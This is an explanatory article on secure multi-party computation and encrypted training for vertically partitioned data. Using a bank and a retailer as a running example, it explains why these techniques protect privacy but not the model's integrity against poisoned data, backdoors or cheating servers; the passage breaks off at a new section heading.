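# Secure multi-party computation and encrypted training on vertically partitioned data: what they protect and what they leave unprotected in the trained model

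## Joint training on private data, and the two kinds of protection it needs

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Organisations that may not show each other their records, for legal or commercial reasons, can use it to train a model on all of the records together. Alternatively, each organisation can keep its records on its own machines and send the others only encrypted intermediate results of the training. Both techniques keep the training data private, but neither ensures by itself that the finished model behaves as it should, because a participant can submit false data, depart from the protocol, or manipulate its share of the input once the model is in use.

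Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. It knows each past borrower's income, the size of the loan and whether it was repaid. A retailer in the same region knows what many of the same people buy, how much they spend and when in the month they stop spending, which may also help to predict a default. Neither company may give its customer records to the other. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a real partnership of this sort, in which the Shenzhen bank WeBank works with an invoice agency to build financial risk models for the bank's business customers.

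The survey also gives a local bank and a local retailer as a typical pair, and says that partners from different industries are more inclined to collaborate than to compete. Partners who do not compete can still want different things, however. Suppose the retailer sells furniture and televisions, and many customers buy them with loans from the bank. The retailer then gains whenever the bank approves such a loan, and loses nothing if the customer defaults.

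### Rows, columns and the training loop

If all the data were in one table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, the bank and the retailer would hold different columns for the same rows. Their data is *vertically partitioned*. Suppose instead that a group of hospitals want to predict which patients will need readmission within a month. Each hospital records the same facts (age, diagnosis, test results, readmission) about its own patients, so the hospitals hold different rows with the same columns, and their data is *horizontally partitioned*. According to *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, the names come from the direction of the lines that would cut the table into pieces. Data can also be partitioned both ways. In a US and UK government prize challenge on detecting financial crime, a payment network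 held the transactions, and each bank held the account data for its own accounts.

The columns a model uses to make its prediction are the *features*, and the outcome it predicts is the *label*. In the vertical case, usually only one side has the labels. The bank, which knows who defaulted, is the *label holder*, and the retailer, which supplies only features, is a *feature holder*. This makes the vertical case harder, because the retailer has no labels and cannot train a model alone, whereas a hospital with a small but complete dataset can. The two companies must also match their rows by customer without revealing the customers they do not share.

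Most of these projects train by *gradient descent*. The computer starts with arbitrary values for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn a person's features into a prediction. It measures how far the model's predictions for a small batch of people are from the known outcomes, then works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. This set of directions is the *gradient*. The computer makes a small change in those directions and repeats the process with the next batch until the error stops falling.

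In *federated learning*, the data stays with its owners, who share only updates or intermediate results. Each hospital would train its own copy of the model and send the changes to a central server, which would average them so that every hospital ends up with the same model. Liu and colleagues describe a different procedure for vertically partitioned data. The retailer runs its columns through a local model and sends the bank the output, a list of numbers for each customer called an *embedding*. The bank combines the embedding with the output of its own local model, compares the resulting prediction with the known outcome, and sends back the gradient the retailer needs to adjust its model. After training, each company holds only part of the whole model, so the bank cannot assess a new applicant unless the retailer takes part again.

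Embeddings and gradients are not raw records, but they can still leak information about them, and this is where the cryptography comes in.

### Computing on shares

Most MPC protocols for machine learning are based on *secret sharing*, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. A toy version works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of every result. To share the number 7 among three servers, the bank draws two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 35 and 81, and chooses 91 as the third because 35 + 81 + 91 = 207, which ends in 07. Each server receives one piece. Two servers that combine their pieces still learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a third piece that would fit. The retailer shares the number 5 in the same way, as 60, 22 and 23.

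*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), a study of false training data in MPC, distinguishes the *data owners*, who contribute data, from the *servers*, which run the protocol on shares of that data, because owners often hand the computation to outside machines. One organisation may be both. In what follows, the bank runs server 1, the retailer runs server 2, and an outside company runs server 3.

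To add two shared numbers, each server adds the two pieces it holds. This gives 95, 3 and 14 (after dropping the hundreds), which are shares of 12. The servers exchange no messages, and none of them sees the 7, the 5 or the 12. *Chameleon* (2018), which describes a system for machine learning on shares, explains that servers can also multiply a shared number by a publicly known one without exchanging messages.

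Multiplying two secrets is harder because it requires combining pieces held on different servers. Split into pieces, 7 × 5 becomes (35 + 81 + 91) × (60 + 22 + 23), which expands to nine products. Only three of them combine pieces on the same server. The product 35 × 22, for example, needs a piece from server 1 and a piece from server 2. If the servers sent each other their pieces, they could reconstruct the secrets.

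The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The servers receive shares of all three beforehand, so no server knows any of them. In the table, *a* is 13, *b* is 44, and *c* is 572, or 72 modulo 100.

| Value | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 81 | 91 |
| 5 | 60 | 22 | 23 |
| 7 + 5 = 12 | 95 | 3 | 14 |
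| *a* = 13 | 50 | 40 | 23 |
| *b* = 44 | 70 | 11 | 63 |
| *c* = 72 | 5 | 90 | 77 |
| 7 × 5 = 35 | 69 | 64 | 2 |

Each server subtracts its piece of *a* from its piece of 7 and announces the result. The announcements are 85, 41 and 68, which add up to 94, and that is 7 − 13 modulo 100. The servers do the same with *b* and the 5, and get 61. Because *a* and *b* are random and nobody knows them, the public numbers 94 and 61 give nothing away. Every server can now compute its piece of the product alone. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) gives the rule for server *i*, with *x* and *y* for the two secrets:

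$$z_i = c_i + (x-a)\,b_i + (y-b)\,a_i$$

One server also adds the public product (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*). The rule follows from writing *x* as (*x* − *a*) + *a* and *y* as (*y* − *b*) + *b* and multiplying out, which gives these four terms.

So each multiplication requires a round of messages and uses up a triple, and a training run needs a great many multiplications. In *Privacy-preserving Logistic Regression with Secret Sharing* (2021), a trusted outsider distributes the triples in advance and then takes no further part. Real systems use a far larger modulus than 100 and build more complicated functions from additions and multiplications, but the principle is the same. At the end, the servers hold the trained model in shares. They can reveal it to whoever is entitled to it, or keep it in shares and use those to compute predictions.

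### Computing on ciphertexts

*Homomorphic encryption* lets someone compute on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues used it in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data* (2017) to train a model for two organisations in the same position as the bank and the retailer. Their scheme is a public-key system, so anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is also *additively* homomorphic, which means that anyone with the encryptions of two numbers can produce the encryption of their sum.

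Suppose the bank encrypts the numbers 7 and 5, which belong to two customers, and sends the ciphertexts, written E(7) and E(5), to the retailer. The retailer holds the numbers 3 and 4 for the same two customers. It can compute 3 · E(7) + 4 · E(5) to get E(41), but it cannot read the 7, the 5 or the 41. To have the result decrypted, it must send E(41) to the holder of the private key. The 3 has to be unencrypted because the scheme cannot multiply two ciphertexts; it multiplies E(7) by 3 by adding E(7) to itself. Simple models can mostly work within this limit because their gradient is largely a sum of the same form. Each term is the product of a customer's error, which depends on the bank's labels, and a number from the retailer's column.

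The encryption adds computation rather than rounds of messages. With the Paillier scheme, which Hardy and colleagues use, an encrypted number typically takes up at least 2,048 bits, and adding two such numbers is a hundred to a thousand times slower than adding plain ones.

The protection also depends on who holds the private key. Homomorphic encryption does not necessarily protect one party's input from the key holder, according to *How can PETs help with data protection compliance*, guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. Hardy and colleagues gave the key to a coordinator separate from the two data providers.

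### Poisoning and backdoors

These techniques keep the inputs and everything that happens to them during the computation secret, but they don't hide what the output reveals. The regulator notes in its guidance that the result of an MPC protocol may contain personal information, and a model can reveal facts about the people whose data it was trained on. This privacy gap has its own remedies, such as adding carefully measured noise. Integrity is a different property. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official US taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list compromising privacy and violating integrity as separate goals of an attacker, and they discuss cryptographic computation only under privacy. They define an integrity violation as one that forces a system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce predictions that suit the attacker.

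*Poisoning* is interference with a model during training. The attacker can insert or alter training data, or tamper with the training process and the model's parameters. Some poisoning merely makes the model worse. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker corrupts the training so that the model makes a prediction of the attacker's choice whenever a particular signal, the *trigger*, is present, and otherwise behaves normally. In image recognition, the trigger may be a small square of white pixels. The retailer might use an odd combination of purchases, such as a gift card of a certain value and a packet of seeds in the same week, and the model would classify any applicant with that combination on record as a safe borrower. Attackers can also target a handful of particular people without using a trigger, which Chaudhari and colleagues call a targeted attack.

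A backdoor attack with an artificial trigger requires control over the inputs at prediction time as well as over the training data, because someone has to insert the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues state this requirement for backdoor attacks in general. But in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) also built "semantic backdoors", which respond to features that occur naturally in the input. In one of their experiments, an image classifier labelled cars of a certain colour as birds, without anyone altering the pictures. A retailer could plant a backdoor of this kind and do nothing more, because customers who happened to buy the goods that act as the trigger would activate it.

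Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary test data, and the *attack success rate* is the share of targeted inputs that get the attacker's prediction. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past customers and the model classifies 920 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. Someone who knows the trigger then adds it to the records of 100 customers who defaulted, and the model rates 97 of them as safe, an attack success rate of 97%. The bank will normally see only the 92%, since it does not know what trigger to try. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trace the problem to the size of modern neural networks, which have much more capacity than their task requires. A good test score is evidence that the model has learned the task, but it does not rule out a backdoor.

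### Three conditions for an honest model

A model has integrity if it behaves as it would have after honest training on truthful data. This requires three conditions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

*Computation integrity* means that the servers carried out the agreed training algorithm correctly on the inputs they received. Suppose that, in the earlier multiplication of 7 by 5, the retailer's server announces 42 instead of 41. The public number becomes 95 instead of 94, and even if all three servers follow the rest of the protocol correctly, their shares add up to 40 instead of 35, as if the bank had submitted 8 instead of 7. Nobody notices in this bare version of the protocol, because every number the servers see looks random whether it is right or wrong. A false *c* in a triple also corrupts the product without being noticed, and *SoK* (2025), an overview of MPC protocols,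 notes that many papers deal with producing and checking triples. Cryptographers call this property *correctness*, and they have protocols that enforce it even when some of the servers cheat.

*Data integrity* means that the inputs were truthful and that nobody crafted them to mislead the model. It fails if the retailer edits its spending records before it splits them into shares. Every server can then follow the protocol exactly and still train the model on false records. A retailer can also damage the model by accident, for example by exporting half of its amounts in pounds and the other half in pence. Secrecy rules out the usual remedy, which is to look at the data. NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* adds that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one whose data is poor. The organisers of the US–UK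 prize challenges mostly left this problem out and gave contestants clean, unpoisoned data in an agreed format.

*Prediction integrity* means that the right model runs on truthful inputs when someone uses it. It can fail even if the training was faultless. When a regular customer of the retailer later applies for a loan, the retailer's local model has to contribute an embedding, and the retailer could send the embedding of a thriftier customer instead. It could also replace its local model, which the bank has never seen. The hospitals are in a better position because each of them has the entire model and runs it on its own patients. A backdoor with an artificial trigger violates data integrity when the retailer plants it and prediction integrity when the retailer adds the trigger to an applicant's record.

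### The origin of the distinction

Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this point early and briefly in a 2018 paper on horizontal federated learning. The paper's main result is that one participant, selected in a single round of training, can give the shared model a backdoor that works almost every time. In a related-work paragraph headed "Secure ML", they write that MPC can help to train models while protecting the privacy of the training data, "but it does not protect model integrity". For the privacy claim, they cite SecureML, a 2017 system in which two servers train a model on shares.

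Bagdasaryan and colleagues also discuss *secure aggregation*, a protocol that shows the central server only the combined updates of all participants and never an individual one. They argue that it makes the attack easier, because nobody can detect an abnormal update any more or trace it to its sender. The abstract of the 2020 conference version of their paper includes this argument.

The paragraph ends with "training secret models on encrypted, vertically partitioned data", citing Hardy and colleagues, and counts this among the "special-case solutions" that are "not applicable to federated learning". The paper sets the technique aside as unsuitable, without claiming that it protects the model where MPC does not. This is presumably because the paper defined federated learning as involving thousands or millions of participants, typically phones, whose locally trained models a server averages,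 while Hardy and colleagues had two organisations with different columns. The term "federated learning" has since widened, and Liu and colleagues treat vertical training as one of its main branches.

The paper's sentence about MPC is a passing remark, and none of its experiments involves an MPC protocol. The remark is right about data integrity and prediction integrity, because keeping an input secret doesn't make it true, but it is too sweeping about computation integrity, because a protocol that withstands cheating servers does guarantee that they ran the agreed algorithm. Hardy and colleagues did not set out to protect the model against a dishonest participant. They assume that everyone follows the protocol, and they find this reasonable because both data providers have an incentive to compute an accurate model. The retailer, however, profits from every approved loan, so it has an incentive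 to compute a lenient model.

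## What a correctly run secure computation guarantees, and what false data does to it

Suppose the bank and the retailer choose a protocol that withstands cheating servers, and all the servers run it without a fault. The bank's guarantees then depend on how cryptographers define a secure protocol. Most of the problems with false data follow directly from that precise definition.

### The ideal world

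The standard definition of security compares the protocol with an imaginary arrangement that cryptographers call the *ideal world*. Lindell and Pinkas (2009) set out this definition in detail in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*. They reject defining security as a list of things that must not happen, such as anyone learning another participant's data or changing the result, because the list may omit something important and because different applications would need different lists.

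A protocol is secure if an attacker who controls some of the participants can do no more harm in the real world than in an ideal world with a trusted party that nobody can corrupt. In the ideal world, the bank and the retailer each send their data to the trusted party, which runs the agreed training algorithm, sends back the model and reveals nothing else. In the real world there is no such party, so the participants run the protocol among themselves.

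Lindell and Pinkas state this formally for two participants, with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, who compute a function $f$ by means of a protocol $\pi$. An attacker $A$ controls one of them and may know something useful, $z$, in advance. REAL stands for the honest participant's output together with whatever the attacker has worked out by the end of the run. IDEAL stands for the same pair when another attacker, $S$, deals with the trusted party instead. The protocol is secure if for every $A$ there is an $S$ such that, for all inputs,

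$$\text{IDEAL}_{f,S(z)}(n,x_1,x_2)\;\overset{c}{\equiv}\;\text{REAL}_{\pi,A(z)}(n,x_1,x_2)$$

The number $n$ determines the length of the cryptographic keys. The symbol in the middle means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two sides, except with a probability that becomes negligible as $n$ grows. In a security proof, $S$ is a *simulator* that runs $A$ and gives it imitations of the protocol's messages. The simulator has no access to the honest participant's data, only to what the trusted party returns to the corrupt one. If $A$ can't distinguish the imitations from real messages, the real messages can't reveal anything beyond the output.

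Privacy follows because an attacker in the ideal world receives only the output. Correctness follows because the comparison includes the honest participant's output and the trusted party always computes $f$ as agreed.

Corrupt participants must also choose their inputs independently of everyone else's, because in the ideal world they submit them before they receive anything. Privacy alone would not ensure this. Lindell and Pinkas give the example of a sealed auction in which someone turns an encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encrypted bid of $101. With the additively homomorphic encryption described earlier, a bidder who has a rival's ciphertext E(100) can add E(1) to it and outbid the rival by a dollar without learning the rival's bid.

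### Five banks and one false report

The definition is strict enough to expose leaks that are easy to overlook. Suppose five banks want to know their average default rate, and each of them has a rate of 2%. A simple method, which Lindell and Pinkas discuss among the common errors in the field, passes a running total around a ring. The first bank picks a random number, say 57, adds its own 2 and sends 59 to the second bank. The second bank adds its 2 and sends 61 to the third, and so on until the fifth bank returns 67 to the first. The first bank subtracts 57 and announces a total of 10, which makes an average of 2%. (As in the earlier example of secret sharing, the banks keep only the last two digits of every sum.)

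No bank acting alone learns another's rate. But if the second and fourth banks share the numbers they saw, they know that the third bank received 61 and passed on 63, so they can work out that its rate is 2%. In the ideal world they would have learned only the total. The method therefore fails the definition if two banks may collude, even though all five followed the instructions.

Suppose the banks instead use an actively secure protocol that meets the definition, and the fifth bank reports 12% although its true rate is 2%. The trusted party in the ideal world would receive 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 and return their average, 4%. A secure protocol must therefore also return 4%, which is the correct output under the definition even though it is twice the true average.

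Lindell and Pinkas include this freedom in their formal description of the ideal world. A corrupt participant with input $x_i$ can send the trusted party any value $w_i$, whether or not it equals $x_i$, and the trusted party computes $f(w_1, w_2)$. The participant can also refuse to take part or quit early, possibly after receiving its own output but before the other participant receives theirs. They write that, apart from ending the computation early, an attacker can only choose its input as it wishes, which they call "arguably, a legitimate strategy".

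A better protocol would not help. Goldreich (1998) observes in *Secure Multi-Party Computation* that a participant can change its input before the protocol begins, and could do the same with a real trusted party. He adds in a footnote that this can be prevented where the other participants can verify the inputs, since a participant must then join with its correct input or stay out. If a regulator had signed each bank's default rate, for example, the protocol could check the signatures and reject the 12. The retailer's sales records carry no such signature, because only the retailer was there to record the sales.

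The definition therefore covers computation integrity but not data integrity, and it doesn't limit what the output reveals. If only two banks compute the average of their rates, each can work out the other's rate exactly from the result and its own rate, however good the protocol is. Lindell and Pinkas treat whether a function is safe to compute as a separate question to settle beforehand. Participants in joint training have to ask this about their model, and also how much one of them could affect the model with a false dataset.

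### A system that binds participants to their data

Designers of secure training systems know about the problem. Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) built *Helen* for organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time. Two large North American banks had described such a case to them. Criminals hide money by moving it between institutions, so a good model for detecting money laundering needs data from several banks, but the two banks were not comfortable trusting their competitors' behaviour. Helen therefore protects each participant even if all the others are corrupt and work together.

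The system trains linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results to make a prediction. With four participants who each had 100,000 rows and 90 features, training took less than three hours. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a standard training algorithm would have taken three months under a general-purpose actively secure protocol.

In Helen, each participant first computes two summaries of its data. If $X$ is its table of features, $y$ its column of labels, $I$ the identity matrix and $\rho$ a fixed public number, the summaries are

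$$A = (X^T X + \rho I)^{-1}, \qquad b = X^T y$$

The size of the summaries depends on the number of columns, not the number of rows, which is one reason for the speed. Each participant encrypts its summaries and sends them to all the others. The encrypted summaries serve as a *commitment*, a cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it, so the others can detect any later change. At each later step, the participant must prove that it computed with the summaries it committed to, again without revealing them. It therefore can't switch datasets partway through training or pass off another participant's data as its own.

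This procedure does not test whether $X$ and $y$ are true, and its security argument relies on participants being free to choose them. To prove efficiently that the two summaries are consistent, a participant splits $X$ into simpler matrices, some of which it can choose freely, and proves certain relations between them. Zheng and colleagues argue that this gives a dishonest participant no extra power, because it could have chosen any $X$ and $y$ to begin with.

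The Helen paper states that Helen does not prevent poisoning, and it calls defences against poisoning "orthogonal" to its goal. It briefly suggests three: checking before training that the inputs lie within certain intervals, using cross-validation during training to find participants who contribute nothing useful, and fine-tuning or pruning the model afterwards. An interval check would catch a default rate of 400%, but not the fifth bank's 12%, unless the limit were so tight that it also excluded honest banks with riskier customers.

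"Orthogonal" is a fair description of the cryptography, since a project could add such defences and keep all of Helen's proven guarantees. In practice, however, the secrecy makes the defences harder to build.

### One poisoned owner among twenty

One false input can easily shift an average of five numbers. A model trained on the records of twenty organisations might be harder to corrupt, because nineteen honest datasets could outweigh a false one. Chaudhari and colleagues seem to have been the first to test this systematically. They cite earlier work by Escudero and colleagues, in which participants planted a backdoor by cheating during a passively secure protocol, an attack that active security would stop. Chaudhari and colleagues studied data owners who follow the protocol but falsify their data.

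They used MP-SPDZ, a software library of MPC protocols, in four settings that each allowed for one corrupt server. Two were passively secure, with two and three servers, and two were actively secure, with three and four servers.

In the first experiment, twenty data owners each held part of the images used to train a model to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. The model was a logistic regression, which gives every pixel a weight and adds up the weighted brightness values. One owner took 100 images of a one, turned the top left pixel white, labelled the images as sevens and secret-shared them together with its ordinary data. After training, the model classified all 100 of the attacker's target images as sevens, while its accuracy on clean images was about 99%. The results were similar in all four settings.

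The nineteen honest datasets did not counteract the false one because the corner pixel has the value 0 in their images, which show white digits on black with an empty margin. In gradient descent, an image changes a pixel's weight in proportion to that pixel's brightness, so honest images leave the corner pixel's weight unchanged, no matter how many there are. The 100 poisoned images push that weight towards "seven" until it outweighs the rest of the picture.

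This is also why accuracy on clean test images does not reveal the problem. The corner pixel is 0 in an ordinary test image, so its weight adds nothing to the prediction, however large that weight has become.

The second experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. Ten owners supplied the data, one of them supplying poisoned data, and the model was a neural network with three hidden layers. The backdoor made the network classify T-shirts as trousers. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, in which the malicious owner put false labels on 100 particular images to make the model misclassify them. The table shows the results for the backdoor and for a targeted attack on images that a model would normally classify with high confidence.

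| Protocol | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers, passively secure | Backdoor | 84.07% | 100% |
| Three servers, passively secure | Targeted | 82.27% | 100% |
| Four servers, actively secure | Backdoor | 84.12% | 100% |
| Four servers, actively secure | Targeted | 82.34% | 100% |

The actively secure protocol took about two and a half times as long as the passively secure one for each pass through the training data, and the attacks worked just as well. By definition, a secure protocol must reproduce what the trusted party in the ideal world would return. Given the same ten datasets, that party would train a network with the same backdoor. A server that dropped the poisoned images would be violating the protocol. Active and passive security differ in what a corrupt server may do with the shares, but the owner had altered its data before splitting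 it into shares.

The backdoored networks' accuracy of about 84% would not have aroused suspicion. It differed by only about a quarter of a percentage point from that of SafeNet, the defence that Chaudhari and colleagues propose, which reached 84.36% on the same task with a backdoor success rate of 0%.

Chaudhari and colleagues go further, writing in their introduction that monitoring standard accuracy metrics cannot reveal their attacks. That claim is too strong for the targeted attacks. On the handwritten digits, the targeted attack on high-confidence images succeeded 98% of the time but lowered the model's clean accuracy by about 10%. The attack on low-confidence images succeeded 94% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by about 5%. Without a trigger, the model has to misclassify images that look like ordinary ones, and a model as simple as a logistic regression can't do this without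 also misclassifying some similar images. The larger network that classified the clothing images lost only about two percentage points of accuracy.

Someone who knows that 99% accuracy is possible can easily see a fall to 89%, but the participants in a joint project often don't know what accuracy to expect, because nobody has trained a model on their combined data before. Each can compare the joint model with one trained on its own data alone. In Chaudhari and colleagues' tests, a single owner's model classified about 72% of the clothes correctly, so a poisoned joint model with an accuracy of 82% looks like a success by comparison.

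Anyone who looked through the poisoned owner's digit images would find 100 ones labelled "seven" with a white dot in the same corner, but only the owner can look, because the servers hold only shares. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) note in *UTrace* that standard data sanitisation methods, which search a dataset for suspicious examples, cannot be applied directly when the data has to stay private. They add that stealthy attacks may require control of less than 1% of the training set. The servers can still run a check on the shares, but somebody has to decide in advance what it should look for, without browsing the data.

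These experiments are limited evidence because the models and pictures were small and all owners had the same columns, like the hospitals that predict readmissions. The owner whose data was poisoned also had labels to falsify. The retailer in the loan project has no labels, so it could not copy the attack on the digits directly and would have to attack through its features alone.

### A definition that covers the data owners

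Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the definition of security needed an addition. They point out that earlier work on MPC for machine learning implicitly assumes that no attacker has influenced the training data. In their threat model, an attacker poisons the datasets of up to *t* of *m* data owners and also corrupts up to *T* of *N* servers. In the experiment with the digits, *m* was 20, *t* and *T* were both 1, and *N* was two, three or four, depending on the protocol. The poisoned owners may coordinate their false data, but they do not interfere with the protocol after secret-sharing it.

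The numbers *t* and *T* need not be related. If twenty hospitals hire three computing companies to run the servers, the project has to estimate separately how many companies might cheat and how many hospitals might submit false records.

A training protocol is secure against this attacker if it meets two conditions. It must securely carry out the training algorithm, in the ideal-world sense, even if some of the datasets are poisoned. The trained model must also be robust, meaning it still predicts the correct class for new samples with high probability when *t* of the *m* owners supplied poisoned data.

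Cryptographers can prove the first condition without knowing anything about machine learning, but the second depends entirely on the function that the servers compute. Under an actively secure protocol, the five banks' average meets the first condition but fails the second, because a single bank can move the result to any value it chooses. If the banks compute the median instead, the reports of 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 12% give 2%. Two lying banks still could not change this result, but three could. The cryptography can stay the same, since MPC can compute a median as well as an average. The median limits the influence of any one report, so an honest bank with a true rate of 12% would have as little effect on the result as the lying bank.

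SafeNet similarly takes a majority vote among models that the owners have trained separately. This kind of protection depends on *t*, a number that the participants have to assume because they can't measure it. It also needs enough honest owners to outvote the others. The bank and the retailer are the only two owners, so there is no majority when they disagree.

The second condition is also loosely worded. The backdoored model for the digits predicted the correct class for about 99% of new samples, so it might meet the condition if the condition covers only ordinary samples. The condition excludes backdoors only if it also covers samples that contain the trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues go beyond this condition in their analysis and show how to certify individual predictions for arbitrary inputs.

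### Contracts and known identities

People who run such projects may find these attackers far-fetched. The participants are usually a few organisations that know each other, and Zheng and colleagues expect fewer than ten in a typical case. The participants sign a contract, and one that falsified its data would risk a lawsuit and its reputation, so it has much more to lose than an anonymous user of a public service.

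Legal methods are a good answer to some kinds of misconduct. A participant in Helen can stop cooperating near the end, so that some of the others never receive the model. Cryptography can't prevent this in general when most of the participants may be corrupt. But such misconduct is easy to detect, and Zheng and colleagues leave it to legal methods.

Penalties are harder to use against false data because they deter only those who expect to be caught. The bank would have to notice a fault in a model that passes its tests, then show whose data caused it without having seen anyone else's data. Rose and colleagues, who built a tool for tracing poisoned data to its source, warn that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners. Even a correctly accused party can claim it made a mistake, and a court may struggle to tell fraud from carelessness.

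The temptation to cheat can also be larger than the objection assumes. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, analyse participants who want good results for themselves and bad ones for their competitors. In the simplest version, *N* participants estimate an unknown average $\mu$, and participant *i* ends up with the estimate $\theta_i$. Its reward is

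$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (\theta_j - \mu)^2 - \lambda_i (\theta_i - \mu)^2$$

The first term is the average squared error of the competitors, and the second is the participant's own squared error multiplied by $\lambda_i$, which measures how much the participant cares about being right. Suppose the five banks compete for the same customers. The fifth bank knows that its lie added 10 to the total, so it subtracts 10 from 20, divides by five and gets the true average of 2%, while the other four believe it is 4%. Their squared error is 4 and its own is 0, so its reward is 4, whatever the value of $\lambda_i$. If it had told the truth, all five would have got 2% and its reward would have been 0.

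The other banks might expect this and rely more on their own data. Dorner and colleagues allow for that defence, but still find that participants often do best by distorting their reports so heavily that learning together is useless.

They also propose a remedy that could be written into a contract, in which participants make payments to each other that penalise cheating. The payments depend only on observable behaviour, and in expectation they cancel out if everyone is honest, so taking part is still worthwhile. Ten years earlier, Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, had also tried to encourage honesty through incentives. They assumed that nobody can verify whether participants are truthful about their private inputs, and looked for ways to conduct certain analyses so that telling the truth is every participant's best choice.

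Payments of this kind make the objection stronger, because they don't require anyone to prove a lie in court. Two difficulties remain for a project that trains under MPC. First, in Dorner and colleagues' model, the participants send their reports to a central server that can read them. MPC hides the reports, so the servers would have to calculate the payments on shares as well. Second, the cheats in Dorner and colleagues' model want their competitors to have inaccurate results, whereas a retailer that plants a backdoor wants the bank to approve certain loans and doesn't mind if the trained model is accurate for everyone else. The retailer also doesn't have to correct the trained model for its own use, as the fifth bank corrected the average. A penalty for making the trained model less accurate would cost the retailer little or nothing.

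A contract also binds only those who sign it. If an outsider broke into a hospital's database and changed a hundred records, the hospital would secret-share the altered records in good faith. Neither the threat of a lawsuit nor a system of payments would have deterred the outsider.

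## Choosing a protocol: servers that follow the rules and servers that cheat

So far the bank and the retailer have used an actively secure protocol, so false data was the only way to corrupt their model during training. Many systems use a passively secure protocol, whose guarantees hold only if every server follows the instructions. Such a protocol does not provide computation integrity, so a company that runs one of the servers can change the model in the middle of training without altering anybody's data.

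### The case for passive security

Passively secure protocols have less overhead than actively secure ones, which need extra machinery to detect errors. *LRD-MPC* (2026), which presents a way to speed up predictions on shares, gives this as the reason for using a passively secure protocol. Designers of training systems often make the same choice. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network for hospitals that want to find rare cells linked to leukaemia or a viral infection. The hospitals split their measurements between two servers, and a third supplies the Beaver triples. All three have to follow the protocol, and Magara and colleagues suggest active security as a possible improvement. Encrypting the data does not prevent cheating, because a server can also alter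 ciphertexts. Sander and Eisenbarth (2025) state in *SILENZIO* that their system for training on encrypted data cannot detect a server that deviates from the protocol.

The other argument is about reputation. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the research division of the payment company Visa for data like the bank's and the retailer's. Three servers, each operated by a different organisation, train the shared part of the model. Jin and colleagues settled for passive security because they expect the damage to a company's reputation and the legal trouble from cheating to outweigh what it could gain. They add that a project could replace their building blocks with actively secure ones.

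In *CryptDough*, Faisal, Lanz and colleagues (2026) present a system that runs data analyses and predictions under several kinds of protocol. They consider passive security suitable inside a single company, where legal agreements discourage employees from deviating from the protocol, but write that a project between organisations may need active security.

Reputation protects a project only if somebody can notice the cheating. In training, the obvious sign would be a model that does badly on test data. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) set out to show that a server can corrupt a model without making it do badly on that data. Rachuri also co-wrote the Visa paper.

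### Adding an error blind

In the earlier example, the servers multiplied 7 by 5 and ended up with the pieces 69, 64 and 2, which add up to 135, or 35 modulo 100. Suppose the retailer's server, without knowing the 7, the 5 or the 35, adds 20 to its piece, so that 64 becomes 84. The pieces now add up to 155, so the product becomes 55.

In general, a corrupt server can introduce an *additive error*, turning a product *xy* into *xy* + *e* for any number *e* it chooses. It has to choose *e* without seeing *x* or *y*, so it cannot, for example, double the product or set it to zero, which would require knowing *xy*.

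In the toy version, a server could change its pieces at any time. Many three-server protocols store every piece on two servers, so a later change to one copy is detectable. But each multiplication creates new pieces, and a passively secure protocol doesn't check whether a server computed them correctly. Jagielski and colleagues used only errors in computing these new pieces, which nearly all passively secure protocols allow.

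These errors look too crude to steer a training run, and according to Jagielski and colleagues this is part of the reason why people regard passive security as sufficient. To see what a server can do with them, take the logistic regression that the bank and the retailer might train. A customer has features $x$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the customer repaid and 0 otherwise. The model has a weight for each feature, collected in $w$, and a constant $b$. For each customer, the servers compute the gradient in four steps, all of them on shares:

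1. The score is $D = w \cdot x + b$.
2. The predicted probability of repayment is $P = \text{sigmoid}(D) = 1/(1+e^{-D})$.
3. The error of the prediction is $F = P - y$.
4. The gradient is $F x_i$ for the weight of feature $i$, and $F$ for the constant.

The servers then multiply the gradient by the learning rate, a small public number that sets the size of each training step, and subtract the result from the weights. Neither this update nor the subtraction in step 3 multiplies two secrets, so a dishonest server can exploit only the other steps.

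### Shifting, scaling and zeroing the gradient

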